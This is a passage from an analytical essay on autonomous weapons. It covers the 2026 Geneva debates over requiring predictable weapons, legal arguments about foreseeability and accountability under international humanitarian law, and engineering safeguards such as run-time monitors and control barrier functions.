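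The December draft did not require weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that observers at a January consultation complained that such previously agreed language was missing. They also questioned the word "significantly", which would allow a weapon to make small changes to its own parameters. In March, Stop Killer Robots asked states in *Box IV* (2026) to restore the terms. According to Varella (2026), Belgium warned at the same session against deleting paragraphs merely to reach consensus.

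The chair's draft of July 2026 restored the terms. The ICRC listed them, along with the ban on unforeseeable effects, among the parts states had to keep. It argued that the two together put the rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. It was unhappy that the chair had dropped an earlier limit on targets, and asked for a rule confining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

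### How predictable is predictable enough?

At the group's final meeting, which began on 31 August, states argued about what these terms meant. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records much of the debate. Mexico and Peru wanted to keep the terms. Ukraine, which has more reason than most states to want weapons that work under jamming, supported predictability and reliability as common sense, because any responsible user of a weapon would want both.

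The British delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. They are technical terms that appear in many policy statements. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability a weapon would have to meet. According to the United Nations transcript of the 3 September session, the chair conceded while presenting a revised draft that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed language in IHL or as having a shared interpretation.

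The main objection to a ban on unpredictable weapons is serious. No autonomous weapon is perfectly predictable, so a ban without a threshold could cover all of them or none. Two states could agree to the same wording and build very different weapons, each sincerely believing its own were predictable enough. A numerical threshold would not help much, because predictability depends partly on the operator and the surroundings.

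Several states proposed solving the problem with a qualifier. The July draft had required weapons to be "adequately" predictable and reliable, but the text before the meeting left out "adequately". France, Australia and Singapore wanted either that word or "sufficiently" put back, and Britain also asked for "sufficiently". Such qualifiers are normal in the law of war. Under Additional Protocol I, commanders must take all "feasible" precautions, weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage they anticipate, and call off an attack if the harm would be "excessive". The protocol sets no numerical threshold for these judgments, and armies have applied it for decades. In another session, also in the United Nations transcripts, Singapore added that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction.

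Australia's wording was the most useful because it tied the qualifier to a purpose. Under it, a weapon would have to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with IHL. At the bridge, the commander would have to know enough before launch to list the places and kinds of object the munitions might strike, and to judge each attack. Munitions that follow the column but stay out of the village could meet this standard, but munitions that might change in flight how they identify a tank would not, because the commander could not say what they would classify as a tank an hour later.

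The reply is convincing for commanders, but less so for weapon designers. A commander applies the word "excessive" to a particular attack, knowing the target and the surroundings. Engineers need to know from a ban what they may not build, long before anyone knows where the weapon will be used. The bans that the ICRC cites as models made this clear. An anti-personnel mine is one that a person's presence or contact sets off, and the laser ban covers weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. An inspector can look for features like these, but cannot find out whether a weapon is adequately predictable by taking it apart. The precedents therefore support the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, which borrows the wording of the mine treaties, better than they support its proposed ban on unpredictable ones.

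One source of unpredictability, software that can change itself after launch, is open to inspection. A ban on in-field learning in target selection would need no qualifier such as "adequately", although states would still have to agree on how to verify it. Software that is fixed before launch, however opaque, would then be judged for each weapon and each use, where such a qualifier works reasonably well.

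### What survived

The chair's revised draft of 3 September kept the disputed terms and added an explanation of what they meant in this context. Switzerland called the text a minimum, and South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept it. Talks continued through the next day, and the group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, though the adoption is officially dated 4 September.

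The adopted report no longer contains the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch says it also lost references to design and development and to ethical considerations. The organization blames states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support, though it does not say which state objected to which words. Austria complained to a later meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

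The first of the three remaining limits on adaptation is that people must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to anticipate in different circumstances. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, In den Bosch described this as the requirement underlying the report's measures to reduce risk. This limit serves part of the purpose of the deleted words, but it no longer requires the weapon's own functioning to be predictable and explainable.

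The rule on mission parameters also seems to have survived. In a session that the United Nations transcribed, a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood that the rule does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised, for example to navigate or to protect itself. On this reading, munitions that changed course to follow the column would be acceptable, provided the commander had authorised all the roads.

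It is less clear whether the rule covers munitions that learn to tell tanks from decoys. The commander's instruction to attack armoured vehicles on certain roads would stay the same, and only the software's way of recognising those vehicles would change. The December draft mentioned real-time machine learning, which suggests concern about such cases, but its limit applied to changes in the mission's parameters. A state that wanted learning munitions could argue that the parameters had not changed.

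The remaining restriction, a ban on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, was probably in the final report as a restatement of law that already binds states. The chair's summary mentions prohibitions, and Human Rights Watch confirms that the report restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL. On the last evening, Türkiye still counted the paragraph that had contained the ban among those that state existing obligations. Because the report no longer refers to design and development, these restrictions mostly concern how armies use such weapons rather than what engineers may build.

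These limits might not apply to the bridge munitions. On the final evening, the chair gave an example of what the group meant by "specific group of targets" in its definition: a particular formation that the people planning the attack had identified. A weapon that picks its own targets from a general class, such as tanks, falls under the definition, but the chair's explanation implies that a weapon sent against one formation may not. The commander at the bridge did pick out one column, but the chair, like the American directive, left it unclear what happens when munitions have to find their target group again. IHL would still apply to the attack even if the munitions fell outside the definition.

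### The votes of autumn 2026

By the end of the September meeting, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the Convention's parties, a majority. In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution calling on the parties to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. According to allAfrica, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Nearly every state is therefore willing to negotiate, but they may still disagree about which weapons are too unpredictable to use, since the states that had just argued over the word "adequately" could all vote for talks.

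The five opponents lost that vote by a wide margin, but three of them have much more influence in Geneva, where the Convention's decisions require consensus. The Convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November after overnight talks. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia had said in September that existing law was enough and that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions.

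The conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument. A News reports that the group will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Until the experts finish, in 2028 at the earliest, commanders who launch adaptive weapons will be bound by existing IHL and their own state's interpretation of it.

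## The case that the law asks for foreseeable effects, not predictable machines

Some lawyers and several military powers think existing IHL deals with unpredictability. For them the legal question is what a reasonable person in the commander's place could have foreseen. Launching the weapon was lawful if the commander could foresee what it might strike and those strikes would have been lawful, even if nobody could predict its exact path. Launching it near civilians was unlawful if the commander could not foresee what it might strike, and the same would be true of firing a howitzer.

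Schmitt and Thurnher, then law professors at the US Naval War College, made this case in *Out of the Loop* (2013), in reply to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor in Copenhagen who has advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, took a similar view of criminal law in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

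### Reasonable decisions about uncertain weapons

When the review conference ended in November 2026, the ICRC called autonomous weapons "unpredictable". WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains the worry by contrasting them with a bullet, whose path is predictable. But armies have long used much less predictable weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles that were too inaccurate to hit a chosen building. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the Scud was still a lawful weapon, because Iraq could use it against troops in the desert and did hit some very large bases with it. Firing it at cities was unlawful, because it could not reliably hit the military targets there.

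They reason the same way about machines. Even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus can lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, because there are no buses there. But the weapon must be kept from straying into places where civilians live, and it arguably needs a time limit as well, since few places stay empty of civilians for long.

Lawyers also judge an attack by what the attacker could expect beforehand. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that if an attacker reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians, and it kills fifteen because of something nobody could have predicted, the attacker has not broken the proportionality rule as long as five deaths were not excessive for the military gain. By the same logic, an attacker who expected an excessive fifteen deaths but by luck caused only five did break the rule. The test is whether a reasonable attacker in the same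 circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time, would have gone ahead.

All these duties fall on people. Heller argues that the person who chose what kinds of object an autonomous weapon would attack made the decision to kill, and that the weapon decides nothing because it only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, even when the result surprises them. Schmitt and Thurnher find human judgement at several points. Programmers might set the maximum number of civilian deaths the weapon may risk to destroy a tank, and Schmitt and Thurnher think a limit of one would generally be reasonable in an intense war. A commander might then adjust that number before launch. The decisive judgement is the commander's choice to send the weapon into battle, which requires knowing the values built into its software as well as its range and blast radius. If those values do not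 suit the place and cannot be changed, the commander must not use the weapon there.

Heller thinks making these judgements early may improve them, because people who program and launch weapons usually have time to deliberate, while people under fire rely on quick intuition. Heller cites an experiment in which trained naval officers assessed the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. The order in which evidence arrived strongly affected their judgements, they gave more weight to evidence that fitted their conclusions, and the experienced officers were as biased as the trainees. But the experiment did not compare the officers with people who had decided in advance. Heller's point also fits a planned operation better than the bridge attack, where the column is already moving and the commander may have only minutes too.

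Defenders of the existing law can also argue that banning unpredictable weapons would sometimes increase civilian harm. An attacker who can choose among weapons offering the same military advantage must pick the one likely to do the least civilian harm. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that using an autonomous weapon is already unlawful if an available human-controlled one would do the job with less harm and without significant risk to its operator. But sometimes the autonomous weapon will be the least harmful option, and a ban would rule it out. Without munitions that can find the column, the commander at the bridge might shell all four roads, and knowing exactly how the shells scatter would not protect the village.

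### Russia and the United States

Russia and the United States both oppose binding new rules, but for different reasons. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako, sets out the Russian position. Russia accepts that a human commander must answer for any use of lethal force, but says each state may decide how its commanders exercise control. The methods it considers suitable include realistic testing, a way to deactivate the weapon, and limits on targets, area, time and scale. The ICRC wants to make many of the same limits obligatory.

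The American position leaves more room for clarification. In the UN transcript of the September meeting, the US delegate asked for more work on how existing rules apply to these weapons and on when states should review modified ones, and suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about how they meet their obligations. *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva* (Moise, 2026) reports that in November the United States held that existing international law already provided a framework, and proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. The ICRC also wants states to clarify how the existing rules apply but, as Varella reports, it wants additional measures specific to these weapons.

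The words that the Geneva group deleted were closer to the foreseeability view than the dispute over them suggests. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier draft under which states would ensure that the *effects* of these weapons were adequately predictable to the people responsible for using them. A lawyer who thinks commanders must foresee effects could accept most of that sentence, though its words "traceable and explainable" go further than that view requires.

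### What the commander must foresee at the bridge

Suppose the commander is considering letting the munitions follow the column down any of the four roads. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions each require the commander to know something different.

Under the rule of distinction, the commander must be able to expect that the munitions will attack the column and not civilian traffic. The commander does not need certainty, but must know roughly how well the munitions distinguish armoured vehicles from tractors in the day's light and weather, and what else is likely to be on the roads. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a weapon should not attack when a reasonable attacker with the same information would hesitate, and that commanders could set this threshold before launch. The commander at the bridge might require more certainty near the village than on an empty road.

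Proportionality is harder to judge because the commander does not know whether there will be an attack in the village at all. IHL sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths, but suppose that stopping the column would justify at most four. An attack in the village would probably kill eight civilians, and attacks on the other roads would kill none. The column has a one-in-four chance of taking the village road, so the expected number of deaths is two and the plan looks lawful. If the commander considers the village attack by itself, eight deaths are too many.

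The average gives the wrong answer because it would allow munitions to carry out an attack that no officer standing in the village could lawfully order. It would also let a commander justify almost anything by adding empty roads to the plan, since with forty roads the average falls to 0.2 deaths. Averages make more sense for accidents, such as the small chance that a shell will stray into a house. The village attack would not be an accident, because the commander would have told the munitions to attack the column even if they found it there. Schmitt and Thurnher require commanders to consider whether the attacks that follow a launch are likely to cause excessive harm, which fits this reading. The foreseeability view is therefore close to the ICRC's demand that commanders judge each possible strike.

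The duty to take precautions concerns what else the commander could do. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of sending a reconnaissance drone to narrow down where the enemy is before launching an autonomous weapon. At the bridge, the commander would have to do this unless the risk to the drone was too great or it was needed more elsewhere. Excluding the village road would cut the chance of success by a quarter, so the duty to choose the least harmful means would not by itself require it. But if the road crosses open fields between the last house and the bridge, the commander would have to make the munitions wait there if they could, because that would protect the villagers and still stop the column.

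The commander also has to consider how long the weapon has gone without human adjustment. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that as this time grows, the weapon becomes more likely to do something its commander did not anticipate, and generally less reasonable to use. Suppose the villagers have fled, according to the latest reports. If they come back an hour after launch, against all expectation, the commander is not at fault for their deaths. But if the commander knew that farmers returned every evening to feed their animals, their presence was foreseeable, and the commander should have set the munitions to shut down before dusk.

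### Harm that nobody foresaw

Not every breach of IHL is a war crime. The rules on attacks hold a commander to the standard of a reasonable person, so a careless commander can break them. For most war crimes, however, prosecutors have to prove the accused's actual state of mind.

Heller lists three states of mind that can make someone guilty when an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians. With direct intent, the person uses the weapon to bring about the crime. With knowledge, the person activates it while virtually certain that a crime will result. With recklessness, the person is aware that a crime could result and goes ahead anyway. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, while customary law sometimes accepts recklessness. An honest mistake excludes all three, even if it was grossly negligent. In Heller's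 example, a soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot, believing that only a few civilians are nearby. If dozens more arrive while the missile is in the air, the soldier has committed no crime.

These standards give different results in the bridge example depending on what the commander knew. In each case below, the munitions kill many civilians in the village.

| What the commander knew at launch | Breach of IHL by the commander? | War crime by the commander? |
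|---|---|---|
| Good, recent reports said the village was empty, and people returned unexpectedly | Probably not | No |
| The commander had not read a warning that the munitions mistake tractors for tanks | Probably | Probably not, if the ignorance was genuine |
| People were at home and an attack would be clearly excessive, but the column would probably take another road | Yes | Possibly, where recklessness is enough, but probably not under the Rome Statute |
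| People were at home, an attack would be clearly excessive, and the column was on the village road | Yes | Yes |

The commander in the third row knowingly risked the villagers' lives, yet might not be convicted at the International Criminal Court. Under the Rome Statute, a person who does not aim at a result must at least be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and a one-in-four chance falls well short of that.

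The phrase "should have known" comes from the law of command responsibility, under which a military commander is guilty if he or she knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This standard does not cover the commander who did not read the warning because, as Heller explains, a machine is not a subordinate in this sense and cannot commit a crime. Under this doctrine, an officer's superior could be guilty of failing to stop the officer from knowingly launching the munitions at an inhabited village, but not of failing to stop an honest mistake, which is not a crime.

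Critics call such cases accountability gaps. Heller replies that the same gaps exist when soldiers make honest mistakes with ordinary weapons, so critics need to show that autonomous weapons would make them larger. He adds that the number of people involved in building and using an autonomous weapon may help prosecutors. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

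That example is doubtful because aiding a crime normally requires that somebody commit it, and on Heller's facts the officer did not. Schmitt and Thurnher also deny that designers could be guilty of war crimes committed with their weapons, unless they designed a weapon specifically to commit one. Two of the main defences of existing law therefore conflict on whether anyone would be held responsible for the policemen's deaths. The state might be, since it can be responsible for breaches of IHL even if no individual committed a crime, and it can discipline officers for negligence. But both depend on someone being willing to act against the state or its officers.

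### Predictable weapons and deliberate harm

Another defence of the existing law starts from the harm that people cause deliberately. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks for a Red Cross conference, S. Kate Conroy (2024) doubts that a focus on predictability will prevent terrible outcomes. She argues that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current wars, and that the AI did exactly what they asked of it. She adds that what counts as predictable enough will probably vary with an organisation's military aims.

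Russia's war in Ukraine supports her point. Mako describes small Russian attack drones that pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable, so jamming cannot break the connection. The pilot sees the target and can call off the attack until the end, which makes the weapon about as predictable as a drone can be. Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and total casualties from them rose 120% from the year before. A rule requiring predictable weapons would have prevented none of the deliberate killings.

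This shows that predictability is not enough to protect civilians, but not that it is unimportant. The worst harms in recent wars have been planned ones, partly because people have controlled nearly all the weapons. We can learn little from those wars about what will happen once armies send out large numbers of weapons that nobody can recall. Scharre fears that one fault might make a whole fleet of weapons attack the wrong targets, and such accidents have had little chance to happen so far.

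Conroy's own remedies would also make weapons more predictable, in the sense that their effects would be easier to foresee. She wants armies to invest in detailed, constantly updated information about where civilians are, and to test weapons against the factors that matter under IHL. She also thinks commanders must know enough about how and why a weapon works to take responsibility for it. At the bridge, a current picture of the village would do more than anything else to make the effects of an attack foreseeable. Her objection therefore applies mainly to rules that require weapons to behave predictably.

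### When the unpredictability is known in advance

The most important objection to the foreseeability view is that it seems to excuse too much. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon sometimes behaves in ways nobody can explain or anticipate, launches it near civilians, and then argues that nobody could have foreseen the particular mistake it made. The mistake was a surprise, but the commander knew that some such mistake might happen, so the launch itself was a failure of care under the foreseeability view.

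Heller largely accepts this. He writes of the "predictable unpredictability" of autonomous weapons, and says an operator could hardly plead ignorance after continuing to use a weapon that had already behaved unpredictably, especially if it had broken IHL. Schmitt and Thurnher say that using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, in a place where the two mix, is the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Defenders of existing law can therefore reply that it already contains the rule the objection describes.

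They also have a good reply to anyone who would turn the objection into a general ban. As with artillery, what matters is whether the commander can put limits on the possible harm. A commander who knows that the munitions sometimes go wrong, but not how often or how far, has nothing to weigh against the military gain. Using them near the village would be careless even if they later turned out to be very accurate.

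Heller's answer is harder to apply to weapons that learn in the field, because it depends on how the weapon behaved before. If a munition's software has changed since its last mission, a commander charged with recklessness could say that this version had never made such a mistake. Prosecutors could reply that, for the same reason, the commander could not rely on the weapon's good record. Since the commander chose to launch it and the villagers had no say, it seems fair for the commander to bear the burden of not knowing how the new version would behave. The existing duty to take precautions can support that conclusion, but no rule states it outright, which is a reason to adopt one for learning weapons in particular.

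### Judging a weapon whose reasoning is hidden

Kwik and van Engers, in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that opaque software can keep people from making the judgements IHL requires. They accept that no weapon is perfectly accurate, and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. They worry that a commander may be unable to form any reasonable expectation.

A commander using an ordinary weapon considers wind, visibility and distance. If the weapon runs on opaque software, the commander must also consider how it will respond to the number of people nearby, to whether they are friends, enemies or bystanders, and to tricks the enemy may try. Kwik and van Engers find no outright ban on opaque AI in IHL, but they conclude that states might be unable to fulfil some of their obligations if software gave people no insight at all.

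Kwik and van Engers then concede most of what a defender of the existing law would want. Like Wood, they think commanders need to know how a weapon responds to different conditions, not how its software works inside. They want engineers to examine the software during development and pass on the weaknesses they find, if necessary as simple instructions not to use the weapon in certain conditions. They cite an American Patriot missile battery that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Investigators blamed, among other things, too little effort to find the system's weaknesses during design. As a result, nobody could warn the operators about them.

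Schmitt and Thurnher could accept all this, since they too require commanders to understand a weapon's limits. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. If testing shows when the munitions are likely to fail, a commander may still be able to make a reasonable judgement before launch despite their opacity, but without that knowledge a reasonable commander will not use them near the village.

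Opacity causes more trouble after an attack, when states must investigate possible breaches, prosecute serious ones and prevent them from happening again. Heller expects digital records to help, since an order or a program intended to commit a crime would probably leave a trace. Kwik and van Engers point out that many weapons destroy themselves when they hit their targets. Both points apply to the bridge example. The launch station could store the commander's instructions, which would show whether the village was off limits. But the jammed munitions could not send back their sensor data, so investigators might never learn why one of them struck a barn. They could at least test an identical copy if the software was frozen, but if it had changed during flight, the version that struck the barn would no longer exist.

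Kwik and van Engers also worry about proving intent. They discuss the American case *United States v. Coscia*, in which a court upheld the conviction of a trader whose software had placed false orders to manipulate the market. The court relied heavily on testimony that the trader had asked for software that would do this. If he had told the software only to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, prosecutors might have had no case. Similarly, a commander might tell adaptive munitions to stop the column by any effective means. The munitions might then learn that vehicles cannot scatter in a narrow village street, and attack there without being told to.

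Criminal law can therefore reward people for not knowing how their weapons work, and this is the most convincing part of the argument from opacity. IHL does require commanders to use all reasonably available information, but breaching that duty is often not a crime. A treaty requiring predictable machines would not change this, because prosecutors would still have to prove what the commander knew. A state could close the gap by making it an offence under its own military law to launch an autonomous weapon without finding out its known limits.

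### Facts and values in the dispute

Some of this disagreement is about facts that nobody yet knows well. Heller's reply on accountability depends on whether autonomous weapons will make more blameless mistakes than soldiers do. The reply to Kwik and van Engers depends on how reliably testers can find a weapon's weaknesses, and on whether armies pass the testers' findings to the officers who launch it. Many honest test results and accident reports would bring the two sides closer.

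Heller quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's view that using highly intelligent weapons is unethical unless someone can be held responsible for what they do. Heller weighs deaths for which no one is accountable against similar deaths in ordinary war, whereas Sparrow considers them a reason not to use the weapon. Better data could show how often such deaths happen, but not whether a low number is acceptable or how much danger a commander may impose on villagers to save the bridge.

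The choice between a general standard and a specific rule depends partly on how much we trust the people who apply it. A standard of reasonableness can fit circumstances that no treaty drafter imagined, which is useful because autonomous weapons change so fast. But the first people to apply it are the attacker and the attacker's own government. Russia says it reviews its weapons, holds its commanders responsible and needs no further rules, while its drone pilots hunt civilians. A new treaty would not stop a government that ignores the existing one. It might still help a conscientious officer with ten minutes before launch, because a ban on in-field learning is much easier to apply in that time than a test of what a reasonable commander would have foreseen.

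## The engineering case for initiative within fixed limits

Bounded autonomy is the usual name for giving a machine freedom of action inside limits fixed in advance, such as area, time, target type and number of attacks. Engineers who design aircraft safety systems would build such limits into the machine and let it choose its method, focusing their effort on making a few limits on its effects as certain as they can. An officer with ten minutes before launch can check these limits using a map, a timer and a list of targets.

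The strongest version of the argument is that predictability and adaptability need not compete, because a commander can want them from different parts of the weapon. At the bridge, a complicated program can search for the column while a simple one makes sure the munitions never strike the village. Kerianne Hobbs, an engineer with the US Air Force, and four co-authors set out this approach in a tutorial, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021). They argue that it lets a designer avoid the common trade-off between performance and safety.

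The simple program does not depend on how the complicated one works, so engineers need not recheck it when the complicated one changes, and checking it gets no harder as the complicated one grows. This matters because nobody knows how to check large neural networks to aviation standards. Commercial aircraft makers have to account for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the complexity of neural networks often rules out rigorous guarantees. If the argument works, reviewers could approve a weapon with opaque software by understanding only the small part that enforces the limits.

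### Freezing the software

Engineers can freeze a weapon's software before any unit receives it. Munitions with frozen software at the bridge could still find the column on any road, but after one hit an inflatable decoy, the others would be as easy to fool as before.

An army can recover part of this loss by learning between missions. The US Air Force uses the X-62A, a modified F-16, to test software that flies the aircraft. The test team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. People can examine such changes before the next take-off. Learning between missions would be harder for a unit at the front, partly because a munition that explodes behind enemy jamming brings back no recording of the decoy that fooled it.

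The engineering argument supports a ban on in-field learning in target selection but gives less reason to ban it in flight control. Suppose a munition learned during flight to steer with a damaged wing, while a separate program kept it out of a village. The learning could change how the munition flew but not where it was allowed to strike, although the separate program would have to allow for wider turns. If the munition instead learned during flight what a tank looks like, it might start attacking lorries without leaving its permitted area.

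### Limits on time, number, area and target

The Geneva drafts asked states to limit the area, duration, number of attacks and types of target. American policy already contains part of this idea. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, requires that a weapon complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander intended, or else stop or refer back to an operator. That text may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

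A time limit is the limit a commander can rely on most, because it needs only a clock. A munition flying at 40 metres per second could reach a point 72 kilometres away in thirty minutes. If a timer ended the mission after ten minutes, the munition could reach only 24 kilometres, and the area in which it might do harm would be a ninth as large. But it would then miss a column that stopped for half an hour to refuel.

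A limit on the number of attacks is nearly as dependable. A munition that explodes when it attacks can attack only once, and a drone with several missiles needs only a counter. Limits on area are the most useful to the commander at the bridge, who knows where the village is, but they work only if the munition can determine its own position.

Limits on target type are the weakest. To enforce one, the weapon has to identify an object as a tank, for example, and that is the same judgement people worry about leaving to opaque software. Engineers can add a cruder check that does not rely on that software, such as rejecting any object less than six metres long, which would protect most cars but not a combine harvester.

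### One cycle of a run-time monitor

A run-time monitor is a simple, separately checked program that watches a complex one and overrides it when it is about to break a stated limit. The difficulty is stepping in early enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but it is already unsafe because braking cannot stop it in time. A monitor therefore has to check whether the machine could still stay inside its limits after its next action, as well as whether it is inside them now.

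Engineers first choose a fallback, a manoeuvre that the machine can always hold safely once it has reached it. A wheeled vehicle can stop. A winged munition cannot, but it can turn and fly in circles. The monitor then repeats four steps, perhaps ten times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as flying straight on for a tenth of a second.
2. The monitor calculates where the munition would be after that action.
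3. From that point, the monitor simulates the fallback and checks that the whole path stays inside the limit and ends in a circle the munition can hold.
4. If the path passes, the monitor lets the proposed action through. If it fails, the monitor discards the action and starts the fallback at once.

This works because the monitor approves an action only if the munition will still have a fallback afterward. When the monitor rejects an action, the munition can use the fallback checked one step earlier.

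Suppose a munition flies at 40 metres per second straight towards the edge of the village. If it banks at 30 degrees, it turns in a circle with a radius of v²/(g tan 30°), or just under 283 metres, ignoring the time it takes to roll. Each step brings it 4 metres closer. The monitor lets it fly from 288 to 284 metres away, because a turn begun at 284 metres would clear the edge by a metre or so. It blocks the next step because a turn begun at 280 metres would cross into the village. In practice, engineers would add a buffer.

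A weapon's fallback also needs a way to end. A pilot can take back control of an aircraft once the danger has passed, but nobody can contact the jammed munitions. They would need a preset instruction to switch off their fuses and come down in a field that staff had picked before launch.

Computer scientists use a similar idea for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) pair the learner with a program they call a shield. The shield either offers the learner only safe actions or corrects unsafe actions after the learner chooses them, so it can protect the machine during learning. Research on shields continues in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which concerns shields that can themselves adapt, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*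 (2026).

An adaptive shield raises the same question of predictability as an adaptive weapon. If the monitor's own limits may change during a mission, the commander must be able to foresee by how much.

### Control barrier functions

A monitor that switches between two programs can be abrupt. A control barrier function gives a smoother one. Engineers define a function h(x) that measures the margin of safety when the machine is in state x, which includes its position and speed. The margin is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes what happens without any control and g describes the effect of the machine's action u. The function h is a control barrier function if, for every state with h(x) ≥ 0,

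max over u in U of [ ∇h(x) · ( f(x) + g(x)u ) ] ≥ −α(h(x))

U is the set of actions the machine can physically perform. The expression in square brackets is the rate at which the margin changes if the machine takes action u. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin grows. The machine must always have at least one action that keeps the margin from shrinking faster than α allows. This limit tightens as the machine nears the edge, where the margin may not shrink at all. The monitor applies the same test to each proposed action and, from those that pass, picks the one closest to the complex controller's output.

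Hobbs and colleagues work through a case equivalent to a car driving toward a wall. Let d be the distance left and v the speed, in units where the car's maximum braking and maximum acceleration both equal 1. At maximum braking, the car needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so the margin is h = 2d − v². If the car accelerates at u, the margin changes at the rate −2v(1 + u). With α(h) = kh, where engineers choose the number k, the condition becomes u ≤ kh/(2v) − 1. The table shows the highest acceleration the monitor allows at a speed of 2. Negative numbers mean braking.

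| Distance left | Margin h | Cautious monitor (k = 0.5) | Bold monitor (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 0.5 | 1 (no restriction) |
| 4 | 4 | −0.5 | 1 (no restriction) |
| 2.5 | 1 | −0.875 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The cautious monitor brakes early and gently, while the less cautious one lets the complex controller run for longer and then brakes hard. In theory, neither car ever hits the wall.

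However, the guarantee covers only the mathematical model. If worn brakes give a deceleration of 0.9 where the engineers assumed 1, a car at a distance of 2 and a speed of 2 needs 2.22 to stop, so it hits the wall even though the monitor worked correctly. Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs from it significantly, and that engineers should also have some confidence in the complex controller. Engineers can allow for known errors by building them into the model, but this makes the safe region smaller.

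### Monitors in real aircraft

The US Air Force has used a switching monitor on its F-16s since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path the jet would take if it pulled up now and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* notes that the pilot can override it.

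In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could do this without any information about why the jet was heading for the ground, and engineers want the same property in a program that monitors opaque software.

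Lockheed Martin credits the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that three-quarters of F-16 deaths come from flying into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The laboratory helped develop the system, so the 98% is a developer's figure. Even so, this is good evidence that a simple program can reliably enforce a limit on where a fast machine goes. Terrain is an easy case, though, because it does not move and nobody tries to disguise it.

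In 2023, software trained by machine learning flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet of them at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. When the software first flew the aircraft, DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency that ran the programme, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

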